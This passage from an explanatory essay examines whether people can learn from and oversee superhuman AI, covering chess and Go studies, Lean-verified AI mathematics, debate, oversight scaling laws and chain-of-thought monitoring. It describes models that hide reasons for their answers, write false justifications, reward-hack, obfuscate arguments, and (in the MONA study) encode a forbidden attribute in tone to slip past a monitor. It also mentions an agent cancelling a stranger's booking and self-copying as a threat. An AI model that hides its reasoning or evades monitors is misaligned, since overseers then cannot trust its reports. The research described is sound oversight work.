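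This measure of novelty is imperfect because it shows only what grandmasters have played, and they may understand ideas they never had the chance to use. AlphaZero's knowledge also overlaps a good deal with human knowledge. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could recover many human chess concepts from the network, although its training did not encourage it to play like a person.

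### What four grandmasters learned

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, and no two had the same set. In the first phase, they tried to find the best move in four puzzles per concept. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and the continuations it had calculated. In the third, they tried to solve new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together or described the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

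| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's moves | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The table uses the preprint's percentages. The journal version lists the fourth grandmaster's last score as 7 of 15, but the gain it reports is consistent with 7 of 16.

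In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack a knight, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so the detour helps White even though it seems to waste a move. White can then give up the queen, the strongest piece, for a bishop and a knight and still be ahead. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. The grandmaster solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the four new ones. In another puzzle on the same concept, he described a move as useful and called the pawn advance it prepares "not natural".

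The gains are encouraging but small. Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers in 52 puzzles to 24, and the fourth grandmaster improved by one puzzle. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error appears too low. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. Since scores can only change by whole numbers, the standard error must be at least 0.32 to fit these counts. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error at 0.32.

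The study had no control group of grandmasters. The researchers compared the concept puzzles with random positions from AlphaZero's games when they taught the student program, but not when they taught people. The grandmasters might therefore have improved because they learned to expect strange moves, rather than because they learned the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think grandmasters are less susceptible to it because they look for unusual ideas anyway. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

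According to the preprint, one grandmaster failed to learn one of the concepts. Four puzzles before and four after are too few to show that the concept is beyond human reach. Suppose a grandmaster learned a concept, and his chance of solving each puzzle rose from 25% to 50%. He would still do no better on the second set of four about a third of the time. Across 13 concepts, one would expect four or five such results, and the study had five. Limited time or the lack of any verbal explanation might also account for a failure.

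The experiment also could not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn, because the researchers had selected only teachable concepts. The 97.6% they removed are not all too hard for people to learn, since the filter tested whether a program could learn them, and some of them were probably familiar or useless. But if AlphaZero had an idea that nobody could teach, this method would have removed it before any grandmaster saw it.

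### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go players have had years to learn from machines, and their games provide a much larger sample. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. The researchers used KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person, to find its preferred alternative to each move and estimate how likely each choice was to win. If KataGo's move would win 60% of the time and the player's move 57%, the player's decision scored 100 − (60 − 57) = 97.

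The average quality of Go players' moves changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and strong Go programs became available in 2017. Players also began to depart earlier from sequences played in older games.

These new moves also improved. Before 2016, the first move in a game to depart from all earlier games scored on average 0.61 percentage points lower than other moves, after Shin and colleagues adjusted for the player and the stage of the game. By 2021, other moves had improved by 0.60 points and the new moves by 1.11, which reduced the gap to 0.09 points.

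Players could have achieved some of this by memorising a program's moves without understanding them. But when Shin and colleagues removed the 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the rest still showed a similar improvement. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21, 99% of games have diverged from all earlier sequences, so players could not have memorised the exact positions. Players also responded better when an opponent had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, where someone who had only memorised such lines would not have known how to reply. Memorisation may explain part of the improvement, but these tests make it very unlikely to explain all of it.

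A natural experiment supports the idea that the programs caused the change, which the timing alone does not prove. *Computers and chess masters* reports that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. It also describes a study by Choi and others in which the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

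Go players may already have been starting to play more like machines. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of 300 years of games in which human moves matched those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero more and more often over time, and much more often after 2017. The program's style was therefore not completely foreign to human play.

People have learned only part of what the programs can do. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that AlphaGo Zero has an Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, of 5,185 and that no human has exceeded 3,900. By the usual formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it. Go players can now understand many of the machines' moves, including Move 37, but they still cannot calculate as many continuations during a game as the programs can.

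### Passing on a machine's strategy

People can keep what a machine discovers only if they can teach it to one another. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, tested this with 1,155 people, who made ten moves through a network of linked nodes. Each link added or subtracted points, and participants could see only the links leading from their current node.

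The obvious strategy was to take the best link available, which could earn at most 2,000 points from ten gains of 200. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 to reach links worth 400. Taking seven of those links would give a total of 7 × 400 − 3 × 50 = 2,650 points. A small reinforcement learning program found this strategy after about five minutes of training, but none of the 195 people in the first generation did.

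Brinkmann and colleagues arranged the participants in 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Fifteen populations had only people. In the other 15, the program filled three of the eight places in the first generation. Each later participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether that player was a person or a machine. The participant watched the chosen player solve four networks, copied the moves, tried to solve each network alone, and then solved four new ones for the next generation to learn from.

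Players in nine of the 15 mixed populations still used the machines' strategy in the last generation, long after the machines had gone. The other six populations learned it and then lost it. In the human-only populations, one person out of 600 discovered the strategy, and four others learned it from that person.

In the mixed populations, about 30% to 50% of people in each later generation could describe the strategy in writing. The rest either had not learned it or used it without putting it into words. Those who described it probably understood why it worked, because every network was new and they could not repeat someone else's moves.

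The researchers designed the task so that the strategy would be hard to find but fairly easy to learn. In pilot experiments, people found simpler strategies without a machine's help, while strategies that required long, exact sequences were too complicated for them to learn and pass on. In the final design, the strategy was simply to accept some losses early to reach the biggest gains. The experiment shows that people can adopt a plan they would almost never have thought of, but it does not show how many machine plans are this simple.

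Brinkmann and colleagues cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a machine whose discoveries people have not learned in this way. Biologists use its predictions, but the program has not given them a new intuition for how proteins fold. They can still benefit from it without understanding how it reaches its answers, because they can compare a predicted shape with a measured one.

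### From board games to other plans

In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and a move has no effects outside the game. The studies therefore provide little evidence about plans that depend on something people do not know, such as an undiscovered flaw in a company's software. They do show that people can understand at least some of a superhuman player's ideas, which is evidence against the view that a better planner's ideas will generally be as incomprehensible to people as an air conditioner is to a chimpanzee.

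The researchers could also choose what to teach. Schut and colleagues kept fewer than 2% of the concepts they found, and Brinkmann and colleagues adjusted the task until the strategy was learnable. But a person overseeing an AI system has to judge whatever plan it proposes. Her task is easier than the grandmasters' in one way, since she only has to judge whether the plan is acceptable, while they had to find the right moves themselves.

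AlphaZero's training rewarded winning, not convincing anyone. The researchers took the continuations they showed the grandmasters directly from its search, so nothing had selected them for being persuasive. Anna's agent might be different. If its training rewarded plans that users approved, that training would also favour explanations that won approval, whether or not they were true. The robot claw that only appeared to hold an object earned its reward in the same way. This matters most when a person depends on the system for new facts, because they may be unable to tell which are false. The tenth-century woman could check a claim about compressed air but had no way to check one about electricity.

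Wiener's worry about time applies here too, because an AI can carry out a plan faster than people may be able to understand it. The grandmasters studied each puzzle at length, and Go professionals took a year or two to learn from the programs, but an agent can cancel a booking in a second.

Outside games, most of the known unintended plans were easy to understand once somebody had noticed them. The physicists soon saw how the fusion program was using its coils, and the false sales in the study of reasoning models need no explanation. The attack on Hugging Face was harder to understand, and the early reports and the later investigation disagreed about the agents' goal. The difficulty was the amount of material, and the published findings didn't depend on any facts or ideas that were new to the investigators. These cases can't show that every plan so far has been understandable, because people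 would be unlikely to report a plan they hadn't recognised as one.

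## Checking a plan that the checker could not have made

Someone who factors 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order succeeds only on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication, and the checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the factors. The difference in effort grows with the size of the numbers. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit primes almost instantly, but no known method would let today's computers recover them from the product in a reasonable time. If plans could be checked this way, people could safely use plans that they could never have made themselves.

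### When checking is cheap

Checking is this easy when the checker has a complete statement of what she wants, sees the result soon and can undo a mistake. "Two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051" is a complete statement, the answer comes at once, and a wrong pair does no harm. Anna's pottery class meets only some of these conditions. She can look at the class list within minutes and cancel a bad booking, but her instruction was incomplete because it did not mention strangers.

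A business plan can fail all three conditions. Suppose the owner of Anna's pottery studio asks an AI system how to double her profits in five years. It recommends that she borrow money to open three branches, sell beginners' classes below cost and replace two teachers with videos. She also wants to keep her good teachers and stay on speaking terms with the potters who rent her kiln, but she has never written this down. She won't know for years whether the branches make money. By then the two teachers will have found other jobs, and if the branches fail, she will still owe rent on them. Even then, she couldn't be sure the plan was bad, because she would never see how the studio would have done without it.

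Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, reviewed research on AI agents through August 2026. They call an agent's work verifiable if evidence other than the model's own report can show whether it succeeded, followed the rules and caused important side effects. In the work they examined, developers had provided more convincing evidence of agents' growing abilities than of ways to verify or reverse agents' actions. Zhu and Cai point out that a narrow coding agent, whose work comes with tests and a record of every changed line, may be easier to verify than a stronger model that clicks through a user's account.

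### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

AI-written work can be hard to follow even in mathematics, which ought to be much easier to check than business. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results, which an unreleased model had largely written. Even specialists find many of them hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

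According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), about 42% of the main results come with a proof in Lean. Lean is a programming language in which a person or an AI system can write out a theorem and every step of its proof for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. This check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether anybody understands it.

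In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) examined 38 of the most prominent families and recorded a Lean proof of the main result for 19 of them, two of which needed further inspection. Xie did not run the proofs through Lean. The table gives the status of seven results on 11 October.

| Result that OpenAI claims | Lean proof of the main result, according to Xie |
|---|---|
| The irrationality exponent of π is 2, which limits how closely fractions can approximate it | Yes |
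| The Unique Games Conjecture, about how hard certain puzzles are to solve even approximately | Yes |
| Computers can multiply two n × n tables of numbers in roughly n^2.25 steps | Yes |
| The Mahler conjecture, about the volumes of convex shapes | Only for symmetric shapes |
| No procedure can decide whether every polynomial equation has a solution in fractions | No |
| The Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects | No |
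| The Kakeya conjecture, about sets that contain a line segment in every direction, in four dimensions | No |

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the 62-page proof of the claim about solutions in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed. A reader who checked all 62 pages would still have to check both results before trusting the proof.

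A Lean proof can greatly reduce the work of checking a result. One 199-page paper claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spread out, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had not been able to rule them out. Xie had only partly inspected the Lean files, but Leech and colleagues report that the proof is complete and that someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check. They also report that the statement of the theorem takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function. A mathematician who knows Lean can read that statement in a few minutes and leave checking the proof to Lean's kernel.

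### What a checked proof guarantees

Someone who cannot follow a proof can still be almost certain that its theorem is true if Lean accepts the proof without gaps or extra assumptions. The remaining doubt is about Lean itself, since its kernel could contain a bug, for instance. Formal proof therefore offers a way around strong cognitive uncontainability in mathematics, because it lets people know that an argument works without seeing why. However, it only assures them of the theorem as somebody wrote it in Lean, which may differ from the theorem they had in mind.

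A proof checker can accept a proof that assumes much of what needs proving. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalize the argument in Lean, a proof checker. In one, an automated system lacked some of the number theory it needed and filled the gap with placeholder structures, which Lean accepted although they proved nothing. In the other, a team completed the proof, but only by listing the two deepest results it used as unproven assumptions. Anyone who reads the theorem's statement and knows what to look for can see those assumptions.

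The formal theorem can also differ from the one in the paper. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's collection in which the manuscript requires a two-dimensional object of a certain kind, but the Lean version leaves out "two-dimensional", an omission noted in its documentation. Such differences are often harder to spot than this one, because the meaning of a short theorem may depend on definitions in many other files. In a project on Brownian motion, the main theorem depends on 227 linked items. A tool for reviewers narrowed these to 14 that somebody has to read to judge what the theorem means.

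AI systems can help with this comparison, though not reliably. Qiu and colleagues collected 197 pairs of ordinary and formal statements from 18 Lean projects and asked six language models whether each pair matched. The best, GPT-6.1 Sol, was right 83% of the time, compared with 56% for a program that always answered "no match". Another AI model, GPT-6 Astra, drafted the answer key, and a person reviewed only its low-confidence answers, so the true accuracy could differ somewhat.

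Even if the two theorems match, the written proof may be wrong. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof to translate into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, but it factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that product is −1, while the original expression is 1. Astra returned a correct Lean proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The claim is true and Lean accepted Astra's proof, but the argument Astra had been given to translate was still wrong.

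Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, which the company had announced in September with a Lean proof. At one point OpenAI's paper claims to control a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. Elsewhere the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method. The researchers concluded that the Lean proof does not verify the paper's argument, but they did not claim that the paper is wrong.

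The distinction matters if somebody wants to reuse the method. An engineer who needs only the final theorem can rely on Lean, but a mathematician who takes a lemma from page 95 of the paper cannot, because Lean may never have checked that lemma. A company would have the same problem if its staff adapted a formally verified plan by following the written explanation instead of the verified version.

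### Verdicts from mathematicians

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after it published them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. The company also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, but Infobae relays a report that credits outside experts. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an automated referee called OSVerify found that eleven OpenAI preprints each contained a nontrivial mistake that the company's own review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision.

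Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the October results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some serious errors and worries most about the results without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). He said that mathematicians would take time to accept the results.

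The worry about Navier–Stokes had eased somewhat by the time mathematicians met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen, one of the three who had examined the translation, believes the Lean code solves the problem even though it differs from the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, people can trust the theorem but still have to check the long written argument.

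OpenAI handled its next results differently. Three complexity theorists agreed to coordinate the checking of a claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast computers can solve certain puzzles. Two of them helped formulate the hypothesis in 1999. At their request, Inc. Russia reports, OpenAI published both the proof and a Lean version at once. The company also claimed a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Until they release it, nobody outside the group can check it.

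AI referees can help with manuscripts that have no Lean proof, but a clean report from one is weak evidence that a proof is correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes an AI-assisted proof in which OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro fixed the error, and three reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then found nothing wrong. After those reviews, OSVerify found another error that broke the proof.

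### Debate as help for a weaker judge

Most plans cannot be written as theorems, so a person judging them needs another kind of help. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let a weaker judge reliably supervise a more capable system. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed one such method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems take short turns arguing for different answers to a question, and a person picks the winner. Each system earns reward only by winning, so it has a reason to expose the other's errors.

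Debate can save the judge a lot of reading. Anna would have needed 41 days to read every way her agent's messages to ten students could play out. A second agent that looks for flaws can point to the one sequence of replies in which the plan goes wrong, so Anna has to read only ten messages. If the second agent finds no such sequence, that is evidence for the plan, provided the agent is good at finding flaws and is trying to win.

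Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory they require. A judge who reads one argument and checks it quickly can settle problems in the class NP, such as whether a number has a factor in a given range. If the judge instead watches two perfect debaters, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Researchers think PSPACE is far larger than NP. The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which may take an impossible amount of computation, and that the judge never errs on the small question at the end.

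They also ran a simple experiment with images of handwritten digits. A judge program that saw six random pixels of an image named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to support different digits, the judge was right 88.9% of the time. The debaters chose which pixels to show but could not lie about them. Anna would have to judge claims such as "nobody will mind", which are much harder to confirm than the colour of a pixel.

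### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

*Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, describes a serious weakness that experiments with human debaters revealed. A dishonest debater can give an argument so long that the honest one cannot find the flaw, even while knowing there must be one. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them is false, and all look equally plausible. An honest debater who has to challenge one step will pick a sound one 99 times in 100. The judge will then see the dishonest debater successfully defend that step.

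For example, a quick test can prove that a 600-digit number is not prime without finding its factors. Suppose the number is the product of two different primes, and a dishonest debater claims it has no factor between 1 and its square root. The debater splits this into two claims, that there is no factor in the lower half of the range and none in the upper half. The honest debater knows that one of these is false but would have to factor the number to know which. The judge could run the quick test herself in this case, but there is seldom such a test for a business or government plan.

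A judge cannot reject every long argument, because some true conclusions need long arguments, but accepting them all would let flawed ones through. A dishonest debater can make a flawed argument without knowing where the flaw is, so producing one may be much easier than refuting it.

### The prover and the estimator

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, argues for an answer and breaks the argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each claim is true, so it never has to name the false one. The prover then has to show that an estimate is too high or too low, and the debate moves to smaller and smaller claims until it reaches a question the judge can answer.

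For the 600-digit number, the estimator could give each half of the range a 50% chance of containing no factor. A prover that doesn't know where the factor is cannot show that these estimates are wrong without factoring the number, and the trick worked only because the prover did not have to factor it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. The main condition is stability, which means that small errors in the estimates must not change the conclusion much. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all be true is unstable. If each step has a 99% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), but raising each estimate by one percentage point raises the conclusion to 100%. A conclusion that rests on the average of 100 measurements is stable, because the same change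 to each measurement moves the average by only one point.

The new theorem is more realistic because it doesn't require the debaters to have unlimited computing power, but it covers only questions for which a stable argument exists. The studio owner's five-year plan might not qualify if it works only when the loan, the leases and the new customers all arrive on schedule. Both theorems also assume that the judge gets the small questions right, and neither shows that training would produce debaters who play the winning strategies.

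### Human judges and dishonest advisers

Human judges have done fairly well in some studies of debate. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked judges questions about a story that the judges could not read. The judges were right 84% of the time when two people who had the story argued for different answers, and 74% of the time when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was the wrong one in half the cases. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate.

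In both studies the debaters could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew to be genuine, which probably helped a good deal. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites research in which a language model's explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. The judges in the debate studies were also capable of understanding the text and lacked only access to it.

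Chess offers a way to study a gap in skill. In *Lying to chess players for alignment* (2023), the LessWrong user Zane recruited volunteers for a test suggested by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the test, later known as Deception Chess, a weak player faces a stronger opponent and gets advice from three players who are better than both. One adviser is honest and the other two want her to lose, but she doesn't know which is which. She can't rely on a majority vote, because the two liars can agree on a bad move. She can ask the advisers to criticise one another, but she may be unable to follow the lines of play they cite. The games that followed were few and informal, so they illustrate this difficulty better than they measure it.

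Deception Chess sets a harder task than most proposals for overseeing AI, because most of the advisers are lying and the player has to find a good move every turn. If she only had to veto disastrous moves, one honest adviser might be enough, because a line that loses the queen in two moves is easy to follow once someone points it out.

### How oversight weakens as the gap grows

Joshua Engels, David Baek and colleagues tried to quantify the problem in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) by treating oversight as a game between an overseer and a stronger system that tries to get past it. They had language models of different abilities play four such games and measured how a model's skill in each role rose with its general ability. The games were a debate, a test in which the overseer had to find a flaw hidden in computer code, a war game, and Mafia, a party game in which players try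 to identify secret opponents.

They measured ability with Elo ratings, as in chess and Go. If the overseer's rating in a game is d points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

An overseer that is 400 Elo points behind wins one game in 11, and one that is 800 points behind wins one in 101. The rating that matters is the one for the particular game, so an overseer that is weaker in general can still win if catching a flaw is easier than hiding one.

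Engels and colleagues then considered a ladder, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so whether a ladder helps depends on how much easier overseeing is than deceiving. If neither role has an advantage, the ladder makes matters worse. Two steps of 200 points succeed 24% of the time each and 6% together, compared with 9% for a single step of 400. If overseeing is so much easier that the overseer gains 400 points, the single step succeeds half the time, while the two smaller steps succeed 76% of the time each and 58% together.

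The researchers estimated that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability, such a ladder would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% with the hidden flaws and 9.4% in the war game. The rates fell further for stronger systems. These estimates come from curves fitted to games between models from 2025 and earlier, and nobody has run such a ladder on systems far beyond human ability. The stronger system in these games is also always trying to win, so the figures describe oversight of a hostile system. An honest system that sometimes makes mistakes would be easier to oversee.

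### Approving and understanding

Even a good method of checking fails if people have no time to use it. About 58% of OpenAI's 372 families, or roughly 216, had no Lean proof of their main result. If an expert needed six weeks for each, checking them all would take about 25 years of work. OpenAI says the average result took as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Even the summaries fill about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut called going through them overwhelming, Infobae reports.

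An ordinary user of AI agents has a smaller version of the same problem. Suppose Anna's agent asks her to approve 100 actions a day. Spending five minutes on each would take her more than eight hours, and she might as well do the work herself. She could finish in just over eight minutes by spending five seconds on each, but she would approve many actions she does not understand, and the record would list the same 100 approvals as if she had spent five minutes on each.

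Lumbroso argues that much of what people call human oversight is a checkpoint of this kind. Several coding agents, for example, ask a person to approve a command whose consequences she cannot realistically judge in the time available. Someone who understands nothing can satisfy a rule that requires only an approval. But a quick approval can be sound if the reasons are on record and the person has already read them.

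Lumbroso proposes that an agent record, for every important choice, what would have made it choose differently. Anna cannot test a bare statement such as "I took the free place on Tuesday". But if the agent adds that it would have joined the waiting list had the place belonged to somebody else, she or a tool acting for her can set up a practice booking page with a stranger's name beside the place and see what the agent does. The record passes if another reader can use it to predict the agent's behaviour when the situation changes. Lumbroso's own examples come from one user's projects and had no comparison group, so they illustrate the proposal but do not show that it improves results.

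The proposal also lets people divide the checking. In one of the projects, Lumbroso had AI systems build a mobile app in a programming language he did not need to read. He could check whether each screen did what he wanted and question the stated reasons for technical choices, but someone else would have had to verify those choices in the code. The studio owner could divide the checking of her five-year plan in the same way. She knows better than any adviser which teachers she refuses to lose, while an accountant can check the loan and a lawyer can read the leases. None of them could have written the plan, and none would have to understand all of it, but they would still have to wait to find out whether the new branches attract customers.

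## Keeping a system's reasoning readable and its plans within human reach

A plan is easier to judge when the person checking it can see how the system arrived at it. If Anna's agent writes, before cancelling a stranger's place, that the booking form accepts anybody's booking number, she doesn't have to guess what the cancellation was for. Developers can also train or build a system to prefer plans that people can follow, so fewer plans need explaining. Either approach can make a system slower, more expensive or less capable, so its value depends partly on whether developers would accept those drawbacks.

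### Why long tasks push reasoning into text

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into short pieces called tokens and processes each one through a fixed series of layers. Each layer can use only what earlier layers produced, so the last layer's results can reach the first layer only if the model writes a token and then reads it. As Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, any long enough series of steps that depend on one another must therefore pass through the chain of thought.

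Suppose a model has 60 layers, each layer can carry out one step, and a task takes 600 steps that must happen in order. The model can carry out at most 60 steps per token, so it has to write down intermediate results at least nine times.

Overseers benefit from these written results only if they can read them. Korbak and colleagues expect that overseers usually can, because models learn human language before they learn to solve hard problems. Developers can have an automated monitor read the chain of thought and flag anything suspicious. Models that exploit flaws in their scoring often openly write phrases such as "Let's hack".

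On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only from habit, and further training could remove the habit. GPT-5.5 can answer some questions that take people about three minutes without any chain of thought, and cancelling a stranger's booking might need no more reasoning than that. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms, such as a model secretly copying itself to another computer, would require long planning, but they accept that some dangerous actions would not.

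### Reasons a model leaves out

Researchers often plant hints to test whether a model leaves out reasons for its answers. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers suggested by the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers and didn't mention the hint.

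Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 openly available models followed a misleading hint. In 11.8% of them, the model did not acknowledge the hint in its reasoning or its answer. In more than half of the cases, the answer alone gave no sign of the hint. In an extreme example from *Lie to Me* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its chains of thought and in none of its answers, though these figures come from a rough keyword search. Young's rate of omission is much lower than Chen's, but this does not necessarily mean that newer models are more open, because Young tested different models and also counted acknowledgements in the answer.

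A model can also fail the hint test without writing anything false, much as a student who hears that the answer is C may then find a sound argument for C. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in 2026, according to Exame, that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes studying such effects by rerunning a model from different points in its reasoning to see which sentences change the answer. This can distinguish a hint that causes one obviously bad step from a hint that slightly biases many steps.

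Anna's agent might choose a studio because of an advertisement and then give her three true reasons for going there. She could check all three without learning about the advertisement.

A monitor can miss more violations when it reads more of a model's reasoning. Exame reports a simulated security test in which AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra, an OpenAI model, to look for violations by the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not published the number of cases or an explanation. The monitor may have accepted plausible-sounding justifications in the reasoning, or two models from the same family may tend to miss the same violations. In other tests, reading the chain of thought helped monitors catch problems they had missed from the actions alone.

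### Reasoning that people cannot read

Korbak and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 and 2022 in which language models drifted away from readable English when training rewarded them for results. They worry that much more training could have the same effect on current models.

Researchers are still working out how to measure this drift. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes asking a language model to rate a chain of thought for legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person could follow the text. Coverage is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer, some of which can be missing even when the text is easy to follow.

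Developers can also damage a model's written reasoning by training on it directly. If they penalize the model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to cheat without mentioning it. Rewarding answers that look good can have a similar but weaker effect, because the same network writes both the answer and the reasoning.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Google DeepMind that shows how a model can hide information in ordinary sentences. The researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to process invented loan applications. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten version. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention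 of nationality in the rewritten version.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model soon stopped triggering the monitor but still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. One applicant earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When she was listed as Welsh, the model described her as having a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it described her as having "very little disposable income".

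The monitor was not the main cause of this concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so training rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still used the hidden signal. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, and that training it to make accurate decisions then led it to pass the information on in another way.

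A model may also do more of its reasoning in activations, the internal numbers its layers produce, and write less of it down. Some experimental designs feed these numbers back into the model in place of words. Others, called looped transformers, run the same layers several times before writing a token. If the 60-layer model ran its layers four times per token, each token would cover 240 steps, and the 600-step task would need two written intermediate results instead of nine.

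### GPT-6 Astra

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which found that leading models had little ability to change what they wrote in their reasoning. This would make it hard for them to hide anything there.

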